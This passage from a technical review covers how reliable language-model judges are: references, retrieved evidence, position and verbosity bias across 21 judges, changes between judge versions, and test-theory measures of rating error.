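Without a reference, a judge's instructions may affect whether its scores are too low or too high. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge a list of defects to look for, and without a source it flagged most of the correct sentences. A judge asked only for an overall rating isn't directed to look for defects, so it may be more lenient. A developer therefore can't correct for a missing reference by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

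### A record with missing entries

Some judges use a record of facts instead of a reference answer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when that record has gaps, using RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. A newer RFC often replaces an older one, which makes any answer that cites the old one out of date.

Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the faulty answers cited a document that a newer one had replaced. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some conditions they also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed those 24 old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 corresponding faulty answers each judge caught.

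| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Texts, record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record, even though the prompt still contained the evidence that had been enough before. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, restored few of the lost detections. The effect recurred when the researchers deleted a different set of 24 entries, half of which were also in the first set.

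The warning helped three of the judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, judged 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. It wrongly objected to 8 without the record, none with the record, and 8 again when the warning was added. The judges seem to have gone back to ignoring the record rather than weighing it against the texts.

With a complete record, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 faults, but a simple lookup would catch all of them. A developer could run the lookup in software and show the judge only the texts. This should keep the catches from both the lookup and the judge, but also the false alarms.

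### The source text in place of a reference

For summaries and answers based on documents, the source is the best-supported substitute for a reference answer. In one case from Kumar and colleagues, someone asked the average cost of adding a second story to a home. The assistant found three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information, though one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the error when it had the passages.

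A stronger judge can't make up for a missing source, because an unsupported claim doesn't look wrong on its own. On 1,100 claims from 11 datasets, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The cheapest judge with the document did much better than the most expensive judge without it, which cost at least ten times as much.

The judge may not need the whole source. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when given the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error it reported reduced false alarms to 2.88.

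Giving the judge the wrong source is worse than giving it none. In one test, a source from a different question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A long source may help little. On summaries of long documents, adding the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and asking the judge to restate the document first lowered it to 0.665.

### Retrieved facts

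If a question comes without a source, a developer can search for evidence. Searching can help even when references exist, because lists of accepted answers are often incomplete or out of date. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 26 correct answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

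They then built a grader called FactForm. It accepts any answer that matches a reference and checks the rest against a short note drawn from Wikipedia. The search for that note uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias it towards evidence that supports the answer. The judge fills in a fixed form, and software calculates the score from it.

On new questions, FactForm had an average error of 0.077, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, compared with 0.112 for the best judge that had only the references. Removing the note raised FactForm's error to 0.087, so the facts helped, but most of the improvement came from the form and from letting the judge use its own knowledge. When the references were complete, simple matching was still more accurate.

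Retrieval works only if the retrieved text can settle the question. Many of the solar cell questions ask for something like a median over a large number of studies, which eight passages can't establish. Giving Claude Opus the passages raised its kappa only from 0.557 to 0.576. The average score hid Claude's errors because they canceled out. It rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, so it marked 20.8% of the answers right, almost exactly the true 20.4%.

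One of the six systems took its answers from database queries. When Han and colleagues showed Claude the queries and their results, it accepted 26% of that system's wrong answers, down from 47%. Claude could now spot some of the bugs, such as a query that computed a mean when the question asked for a median.

### An answer the judge writes first

A judge can also write its own reference answer before it grades, as J1 often does. This takes only some extra computation, but it adds no new information. In the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o's own answers raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered wrongly. A judge usually can't tell which questions it has answered correctly.

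Having a person check the model's answer first removes much of this risk. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across all five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with human-written ones. It was 0.21 with references deliberately altered to be wrong.

Unverified reference answers are already in common use. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

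## An audit of 21 judges for agreement, repeatability and bias

Most of the experiments so far tested a few judges for one kind of failure. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the same tests on 21 general-purpose judges from nine providers, ranging from the small open model Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges made about 541,000 judgments on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. All ran at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most likely next token, and the researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning wherever they could.

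### The three protocols

The agreement protocol compares one verdict per pair with the benchmark's label. It produces a raw agreement percentage and a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

The consistency protocol covers 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Each judge compares every pair of answers three to five times in both orders, and the software doesn't reuse stored responses. The protocol measures test-retest reliability (Krippendorff's alpha across the runs) and flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.

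The bias audit covers all 21 judges on MT-Bench. It measures position bias by how far the win rate of the response shown first is from one half, and verbosity bias by how closely verdicts follow differences in response length.

Even a good judge can get a meaningless kappa if the better answer always comes first, as it does with the standard loading script for RewardBench. A judge that picks the first answer on 95% of pairs is then right 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the order of the answers in each pair.

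### How much of the gap is chance

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
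| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues argue that MT-Bench has three balanced labels (first answer, second answer and tie), so chance agreement is about one third. But kappa would then be 0.77, which is even further from 0.511.

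The rest of the gap comes from pairs that people called ties, which the raw figure leaves out but kappa seems to count. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) included ties in both figures for 400 MT-Bench pairs, and people had called 24% of those pairs ties. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.440, almost the same as in the audit, but its raw agreement was only 65.0%.

GPT-4o's kappa can be checked from Soumik's counts. People chose the first answer on 39.5% of pairs, the second on 36.3% and a tie on 24.3%. GPT-4o's shares were 52.5%, 44.0% and 3.5%. Chance agreement is 0.395 × 0.525 + 0.363 × 0.440 + 0.243 × 0.035, or about 0.375. With observed agreement of 0.650, kappa is (0.650 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.44.

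If the audit's pairs have a similar share of ties, about 18 of the 38 points in GPT-4o's gap come from leaving out ties and about 20 from chance agreement. On RewardBench, which has no ties, chance agreement accounts for nearly all of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4's raw agreement of 94.4% there should give a kappa of 0.888, and the audit reports 0.886.

GPT-4o picks a winner on most pairs that people consider equal. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is any different, but little to one who only wants to rank two chatbots. Calling more ties doesn't by itself fix the problem. With a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 called ties about as often as people did but agreed with them on only 58.0% of pairs, so many of its ties were on pairs where people preferred one response.

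### Why rankings change between benchmarks

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between some pair of benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark.

The judges' kappas on MT-Bench are close together, all between 0.376 and 0.511, partly because of ties. With the label shares in Soumik's sample, a judge that always picked the answer people preferred but never called a tie would reach a kappa of only about 0.61. On JudgeBench, where one answer is always correct, the kappas run from 0.271 to 0.875.

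The judges ranked 5th to 17th on MT-Bench all have kappas between 0.430 and 0.465. With 2,391 pairs, the 95% margin of error on each kappa is at least ±0.03, so Llama's 5th place there means very little. Its 20th place on JudgeBench is more informative, because it chose the correct answer only 66.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The benchmarks also measure different things. A judge with good taste and weak mathematics would do well on MT-Bench and badly on JudgeBench.

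The prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Soumik raised Claude Sonnet 4's kappa on MT-Bench from 0.358 to 0.522 by having it score five criteria, reason step by step and judge each pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as ties. That gain is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the 21 judges in the audit, which used one prompt for all. GPT-4o gained only 0.03 from the same changes, so a different prompt could easily produce a different ranking.

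### Consistent judges with a position bias

The audit's central finding is that two widely used judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but still favored one position.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
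| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the judges and also the strongest position bias. The two are compatible because the same prompt should give nearly the same output every time at temperature 0, so high test-retest reliability is close to guaranteed and carries little information about the judge. Earlier work cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

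Voting over repeated runs doesn't remove such errors either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* had the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge LLMBar pairs at temperature 0.7. A single run was right 46.3% of the time and a majority vote over five runs only 48.2%, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest position bias in the audit, at 0.002. A judge with low position bias can still be affected by order, because the measure is a net lean in which flips toward the first position cancel flips toward the second. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B when the answers swapped places, though its position bias was only about a tenth as large. Some of MiniMax's flips are probably ordinary variation between runs, since its test-retest reliability was the lowest in the group. Such variation can't explain Qwen's flips, because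 its verdicts hardly changed between runs.

The published figures for position bias and flip rate are also inconsistent with each other. If a judge never calls a tie, its position bias, as defined, can't exceed half its flip rate, because a pair with a consistent verdict gives each position one win and a flipped pair gives both wins to the same position. Qwen's flip rate of 18.9% would therefore limit its position bias to 0.095, but the audit reports 0.192.

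Ties might explain this. Alternatively, the published figure may be twice what the definition gives, since for several judges it nearly equals the flip rate. If so, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash would both fall below 0.10, the level that Norman and colleagues call severe. The flip rates would still support the main point, because Qwen changed its verdict on more than a third of JudgeBench pairs when only the order changed.

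Judging both orders also allows a developer to separate the judge's preference from its lean toward a position. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, model the log-odds that answer A beats answer B as

A shown first: 2θ + 2β

A shown second: 2θ − 2β

where θ is the preference for A and β is the lean toward the first position. Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average is 0.90, so without the lean A would win about 71% of the time. Half their difference is 1.30, so if the answers were equally good, whichever came first would win about 79% of the time. With only one order, the two effects are impossible to tell apart. The model does assume that the lean is the same for every pair.

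Norman and colleagues expected three models built for reasoning to have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did (0.038), while GPT-5.4 had 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094. But the judges ran with their reasoning off or sharply limited, so these results are weak evidence of how they behave when they reason at length.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option around in multiple-choice questions and found that its position barely affected models that reason at length. On the different task of comparing two long answers, however, the trained reasoning judge J1-Llama-70B still changed more than a fifth of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

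### Length and formatting

The highest correlation between length and verdict in the audit was only 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that judges have stopped favoring long answers, because they used only one pairwise rubric and one measure of length.

The measure is also questionable. Longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge should prefer them somewhat more often than not. Values this close to zero for all 21 judges are surprising.

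Tests that add padding give very different results. Soumik took 50 answers, had a model expand them without adding facts, and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. All five judges in that study were also in the audit:

| Judge | Audit, length correlation | Soumik, preference for padded answers | Soumik, preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
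| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Fifty pairs is a small sample, but the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be noise. All five judges preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, each judge chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

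The last column covers pairs with the same content, once in Markdown with headings and bullet points and once in plain prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. Readers might prefer it too, so two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. One of the two people was Soumik, so this is weak evidence about readers in general. Still, the judges' preference is large enough to decide a close comparison between two chatbots.

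Soumik also reports that position bias has become negligible, at 0.04 or less, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can detect and call a tie. On real MT-Bench pairs, requiring GPT-4o to give the same verdict in both orders raised its share of ties from 4% to 21%, so the order still changed many verdicts.

The research organization RAND has published software for running tests of this kind. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software rewrites the responses to be graded. Some rewrites should not change the score, such as adding blank lines or indentation, paraphrasing, or making the response longer or shorter while keeping the same content. Others should change it, such as a rewrite that clearly breaks the rubric. The software then measures how often the judge gives the expected score.

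They tried it with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. These are the averages across the four judges for three sets of responses:

| Change to the response | Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | HarmBench, harmful or not | FORTRESS, security risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated grading) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout only, three versions | 35.0% to 52.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% |
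| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does. The essay results don't support this, because the judges did about as badly on unchanged essays. They struggled to match the exact score on a six-point scale, with or without extra spaces. Layout changes seem to have lowered accuracy on HarmBench, but paraphrasing did more damage on FORTRESS. Most tests used only about ten responses, so the software is more useful than these first results.

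The harness also edits records of AI agents' work. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly passed 15 of 16 records edited to meet the rubric, but caught only 11 of 16 violations inserted into other records.

### Replacing the judge model

Providers retire models, so developers often have to change judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Moving from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. It also raised accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. No other increase in size, and no move from one MiniMax release to the next, made a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

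A larger judge wasn't always better. On PandaLM, a set of general instructions with human labels, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 77.9% of the time and the largest 76.9%. Stronger judges did flip less often on LLMBar, where the MiniMax models flipped 12% to 15% of the time and the smallest Qwen3 flipped 32% of the time.

Individual scores can change even if accuracy stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open judges rate the same machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, although many developers expect newer judges to be stricter. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of specially selected proposals, but on the larger set the difference could have been due to chance.

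Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Of the top 30% under version 3.1, 59% dropped out of the top 30% under version 3.2. A random selection would have replaced 70%, so the new scores kept little more of the original top 30% than chance would have. The rest of the output looked normal. The model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and on code reviews its scores still separated good work from bad.

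Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 calls on material of known quality before a new judge scores anything important. If only the average score has changed, a developer can convert the old scores to the new scale. If the ranking of items has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version, the developer needs to rescore the old items. If nearly every item gets the same score, the developer shouldn't use the judge with that prompt.

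An average alone is not enough to tell which case applies. Qwen's change was mostly a shift in leniency, but 37% of its top group still changed. Ties and random sampling probably account for part of that.

### The minimum validation steps

Norman and colleagues propose five steps before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
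2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps take little work, but the audit's results suggest some changes. Both agreement figures should cover the same pairs, with the share of ties stated. Otherwise, the difference between them will reflect missing data as well as chance. The flip rate should appear next to the position bias, because many reversals can cancel out and leave a net bias of zero. The fifth step applies the bias limit only to very repeatable judges, but the limit should apply to every judge, because low repeatability doesn't make bias less of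 a problem.

The steps also leave out padding and formatting, which produced the largest biases in Soumik's tests. A judge that will run at a higher temperature, or with reasoning on, needs testing at those settings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* adds that developers should report how many outputs their software failed to read and what it did with them. In one of its own experiments, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and nobody could tell afterwards how often that happened.

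## Measuring the error in a judge's ratings

The judges that Norman and colleagues audited ran at temperature 0 and nearly always repeated their verdicts, but ratings vary more at higher temperatures. Psychologists have studied this kind of error in exams and human raters for more than a century, and researchers now apply their methods to language model judges.

### How often judges disagree with themselves

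*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On the SummaC benchmark, the judges labeled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. On MT-Bench, they picked the better of two conversations or called a tie. The table shows agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) and balanced accuracy on SummaC.

| Judge | Agreement between runs, SummaC | Agreement between runs, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
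|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. On SummEval, the two Qwen-based judges' ratings were fairly stable across runs for coherence and factual consistency but unstable for fluency.

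Turning sampling off makes a judge give the same rating each time it sees the same input, but does not appear to make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it makes the judge less accurate, but the losses they found were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation in accuracy between runs. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

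### How many runs a majority vote needs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the majority verdict. On about half of the questions 2.9% of runs disagreed, while on the other half 23.6% did.

Yagubyan then drew smaller random samples of runs and measured how often their majority matched the 50-run verdict.

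| Questions | Runs needed for a 90% match | Runs needed for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 11 |
| Less than 10% disagreement | 1 | 3 |
| 10% disagreement or more | 15 | More than 50 |

On the unstable questions, 15 runs are enough for a 90% match, although the paper's abstract seems to give that number for a 95% match.

Extra runs help little when a judge is almost evenly split between two answers. If it picks answer A 55% of the time, a majority of 11 runs will pick A only about 63% of the time, and a majority of 101 runs about 84% of the time. In such cases, "no clear preference" describes the judge's behavior better than either verdict.

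The 50-run verdict is also only the one the judge gives most often, and it may be wrong. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers between runs, so some of the disagreement may be position bias rather than noise. Repeating one prompt also can't show whether the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

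### True scores and random error

Classical test theory treats a rating X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average rating the judge would give an output over endless repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Yagubyan also had the judges rate each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The reliability of a single rating was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so random error made up 42% and 23% of the variance.

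Averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k and leaves the true scores alone. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the resulting reliability, where ρ is the reliability of one rating:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.60, the average of five has a reliability of (5 × 0.60) / (1 + 4 × 0.60) = 3.0 / 3.4, or 0.88. Reaching 0.90 would take seven ratings per answer from GPT-4o-mini and three from GPT-4.1-mini.

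However, the "true score" includes any consistent bias the judge has. If a judge always gives extra credit for headings, that credit is part of the true score. In the following made-up example, quality accounts for 0.40 of the variance in single ratings, a bias unrelated to quality accounts for 0.20, and random error accounts for 0.40.

| | One rating | Average of five | Average of endless ratings |
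|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Variance from bias | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Variance from random error | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Share of variance due to quality | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Averaging makes this judge perfectly reliable, but a third of the variance in its scores is still unrelated to quality. Averaging over token probabilities, as G-Eval does, has the same limit.

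### Item response theory for judges

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory to test whether judges give stable ratings when the wording of the prompt changes. The theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' ability from their answers to questions of varying difficulty. Choi and colleagues replace the students with outputs and the questions with different wordings of the judge's prompt.

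Each output j has a hidden quality θ_j, which is the same under every wording. The probability that wording p gives it a rating of at least k is

P(Y_pj ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

The threshold β_pk is the quality at which an output has an even chance of getting a rating of k or higher. The parameter α_p measures how sharply the wording separates good outputs from bad ones.

Suppose an output has a quality of 0.8, α is 2, and the thresholds for a 4 and a 5 are 0.5 and 1.5. The probability of at least a 4 is 0.65 and the probability of a 5 is 0.20, so the probability of exactly a 4 is 0.45. If a new wording raises the threshold for a 4 to 1.0, the probability of at least a 4 drops to 0.40, even though the output's quality is still 0.8.

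Choi and colleagues used four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos (such as "tsak" for "task"), one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five words (such as "assess" for "evaluate"). They ran seven judges at temperature 0 and applied two checks to the results.

Prompt consistency measures whether each rating covers a similarly wide range of quality under every wording of the prompt. For each wording, the researchers group the outputs by rating, calculate the variance of hidden quality within each group, and average these variances. They then divide the standard deviation of the four averages, one per wording, by their mean. A result below 0.1 passes. For example, averages of 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 give about 0.24, which fails.

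Marginal reliability measures how precisely the model can estimate hidden quality:

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average uncertainty)

Here θ̂ is the estimated quality of an output, and the uncertainty is the variance of that estimate. A result above 0.7 passes.

The prompt consistency check does not detect a uniform shift in ratings. If a new wording lowers every rating by exactly one point, the groups contain the same outputs as before, so the judge gets a perfect result. A developer could see the shift in the fitted thresholds.

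### Results by model

The table shows prompt consistency followed by marginal reliability for the four SummEval qualities.

| Judge | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Qualities passing both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.29 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.91 | 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.92 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.89 | 0.04 / 0.93 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.16 / 0.92 | 0.08 / 0.66 | 0.09 / 0.91 | 0.09 / 0.89 | 2 |
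| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.09 / 0.89 | 0.07 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.89 | 0.25 / 0.91 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 / 0.88 | 0.07 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.92 | 0.17 / 0.92 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.22 / 0.87 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.17 / 0.86 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.18 / 0.84 | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.36 / 0.83 | 0 |

Four of the seven judges had a marginal reliability below 0.7 on factual consistency in SummEval, although Choi and colleagues describe marginal reliability on that dataset as high throughout. Across all 14 text criteria, which come from SummEval, Topical-Chat and a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4o passed both checks on six and Qwen3-30B on none. No judge passed both checks on any image criterion, because the ratings depended too much on the wording of the prompt.

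The prompts may have caused some of the instability. The printed SummEval prompt first specifies a scale from 1 to 3 and then ratings from 1 to 5.

On Topical-Chat, more detailed definitions usually made judges less sensitive to wording. Asking judges for reasoning as well had mixed effects. It improved GPT-4o's prompt consistency for naturalness from 0.10 to 0.01, but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria.

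### Comparing hidden quality with human ratings

The second phase compares judges with people. It is meant for judges that pass both checks, although Choi and colleagues report results for all seven judges.

The comparison divides the gap in hidden quality between a judge's highest-rated and lowest-rated outputs by the same gap for human ratings. A ratio above 1 means that it takes a larger difference in quality to move from the lowest rating to the highest with the judge than with human raters. On SummEval, the ratios ran from 0.96 to 2.29. Llama 4 Maverick was closest to human raters, with an average of about 1.2, although it had not passed both checks on any of the four qualities. GPT-4o-mini was furthest from them, with an average of about 1.9.

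They also calculate the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution of hidden quality has to move to match the other. This is a poor test of validity because it ignores which output has which quality. If people place three summaries at −1, 0 and 1 and a judge places them at 1, 0 and −1, the distance is zero even though the judge has reversed the ranking.

The distance is also a doubtful measure of leniency. The model centers hidden quality near zero for each judge, so leniency mainly lowers a judge's thresholds. Ordinary correlations between judges' and people's ratings of the same outputs are better evidence. Choi and colleagues found correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for text and close to zero for images.

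*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a related model, with a separate term for each rater's severity, to 17 open judges on SummEval. As long as the judges rate the same summaries, this term can show whether low scores come from a strict judge or from weak summaries.

### Three statistics that can mislead

Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that some classical test theory statistics that seem to describe a judge partly or mainly describe the outputs it grades. To test this, Zhu assembled answers to science questions sentence by sentence, so the correct verdict on every checklist item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer against ten claims.

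On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. In nearly all of these errors, the judge gave credit for a claim the answer didn't make. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with mentioning an expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

Zhu calculated three statistics twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct verdicts. A statistic that measures the judge's accuracy should equal 1, a perfect score, when calculated from the correct verdicts. The pass mark here is five of the ten claims.

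| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

KR-20 measures whether answers that meet one checklist item also tend to meet the others, so it depends heavily on how much the answers differ in overall quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers more varied.

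The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark. It runs from 0 to 1, so it is easy to mistake for the probability of a correct decision. But it tends to be low when many answers are close to the pass mark, even if the judge grades them all correctly.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger pool and estimates the probability that the pass-or-fail decision would match the result on the whole pool. It doesn't measure whether the judge applied the ten claims themselves correctly, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

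Zhu tested only one judge on artificial answers to 13 questions, so the exact figures won't apply elsewhere. The comparison with correct verdicts still shows that none of the three statistics measures accuracy.

### Whether item response theory avoids these problems

Zhu acknowledges that Choi and colleagues don't make any of the three mistakes in exactly this form. But their approach shares some of the underlying weaknesses.

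KR-20 can't isolate the judge because it uses one judge and one prompt. Choi and colleagues vary the prompt, so they learn something about the judge, but marginal reliability still depends on how varied the outputs are. If the uncertainty is 0.25, reliability is 0.80 for outputs whose quality has a variance of 1, but 0.50 for outputs whose quality has a variance of 0.25. Fixing the scale of hidden quality doesn't solve this, because less varied outputs then produce more uncertain estimates.

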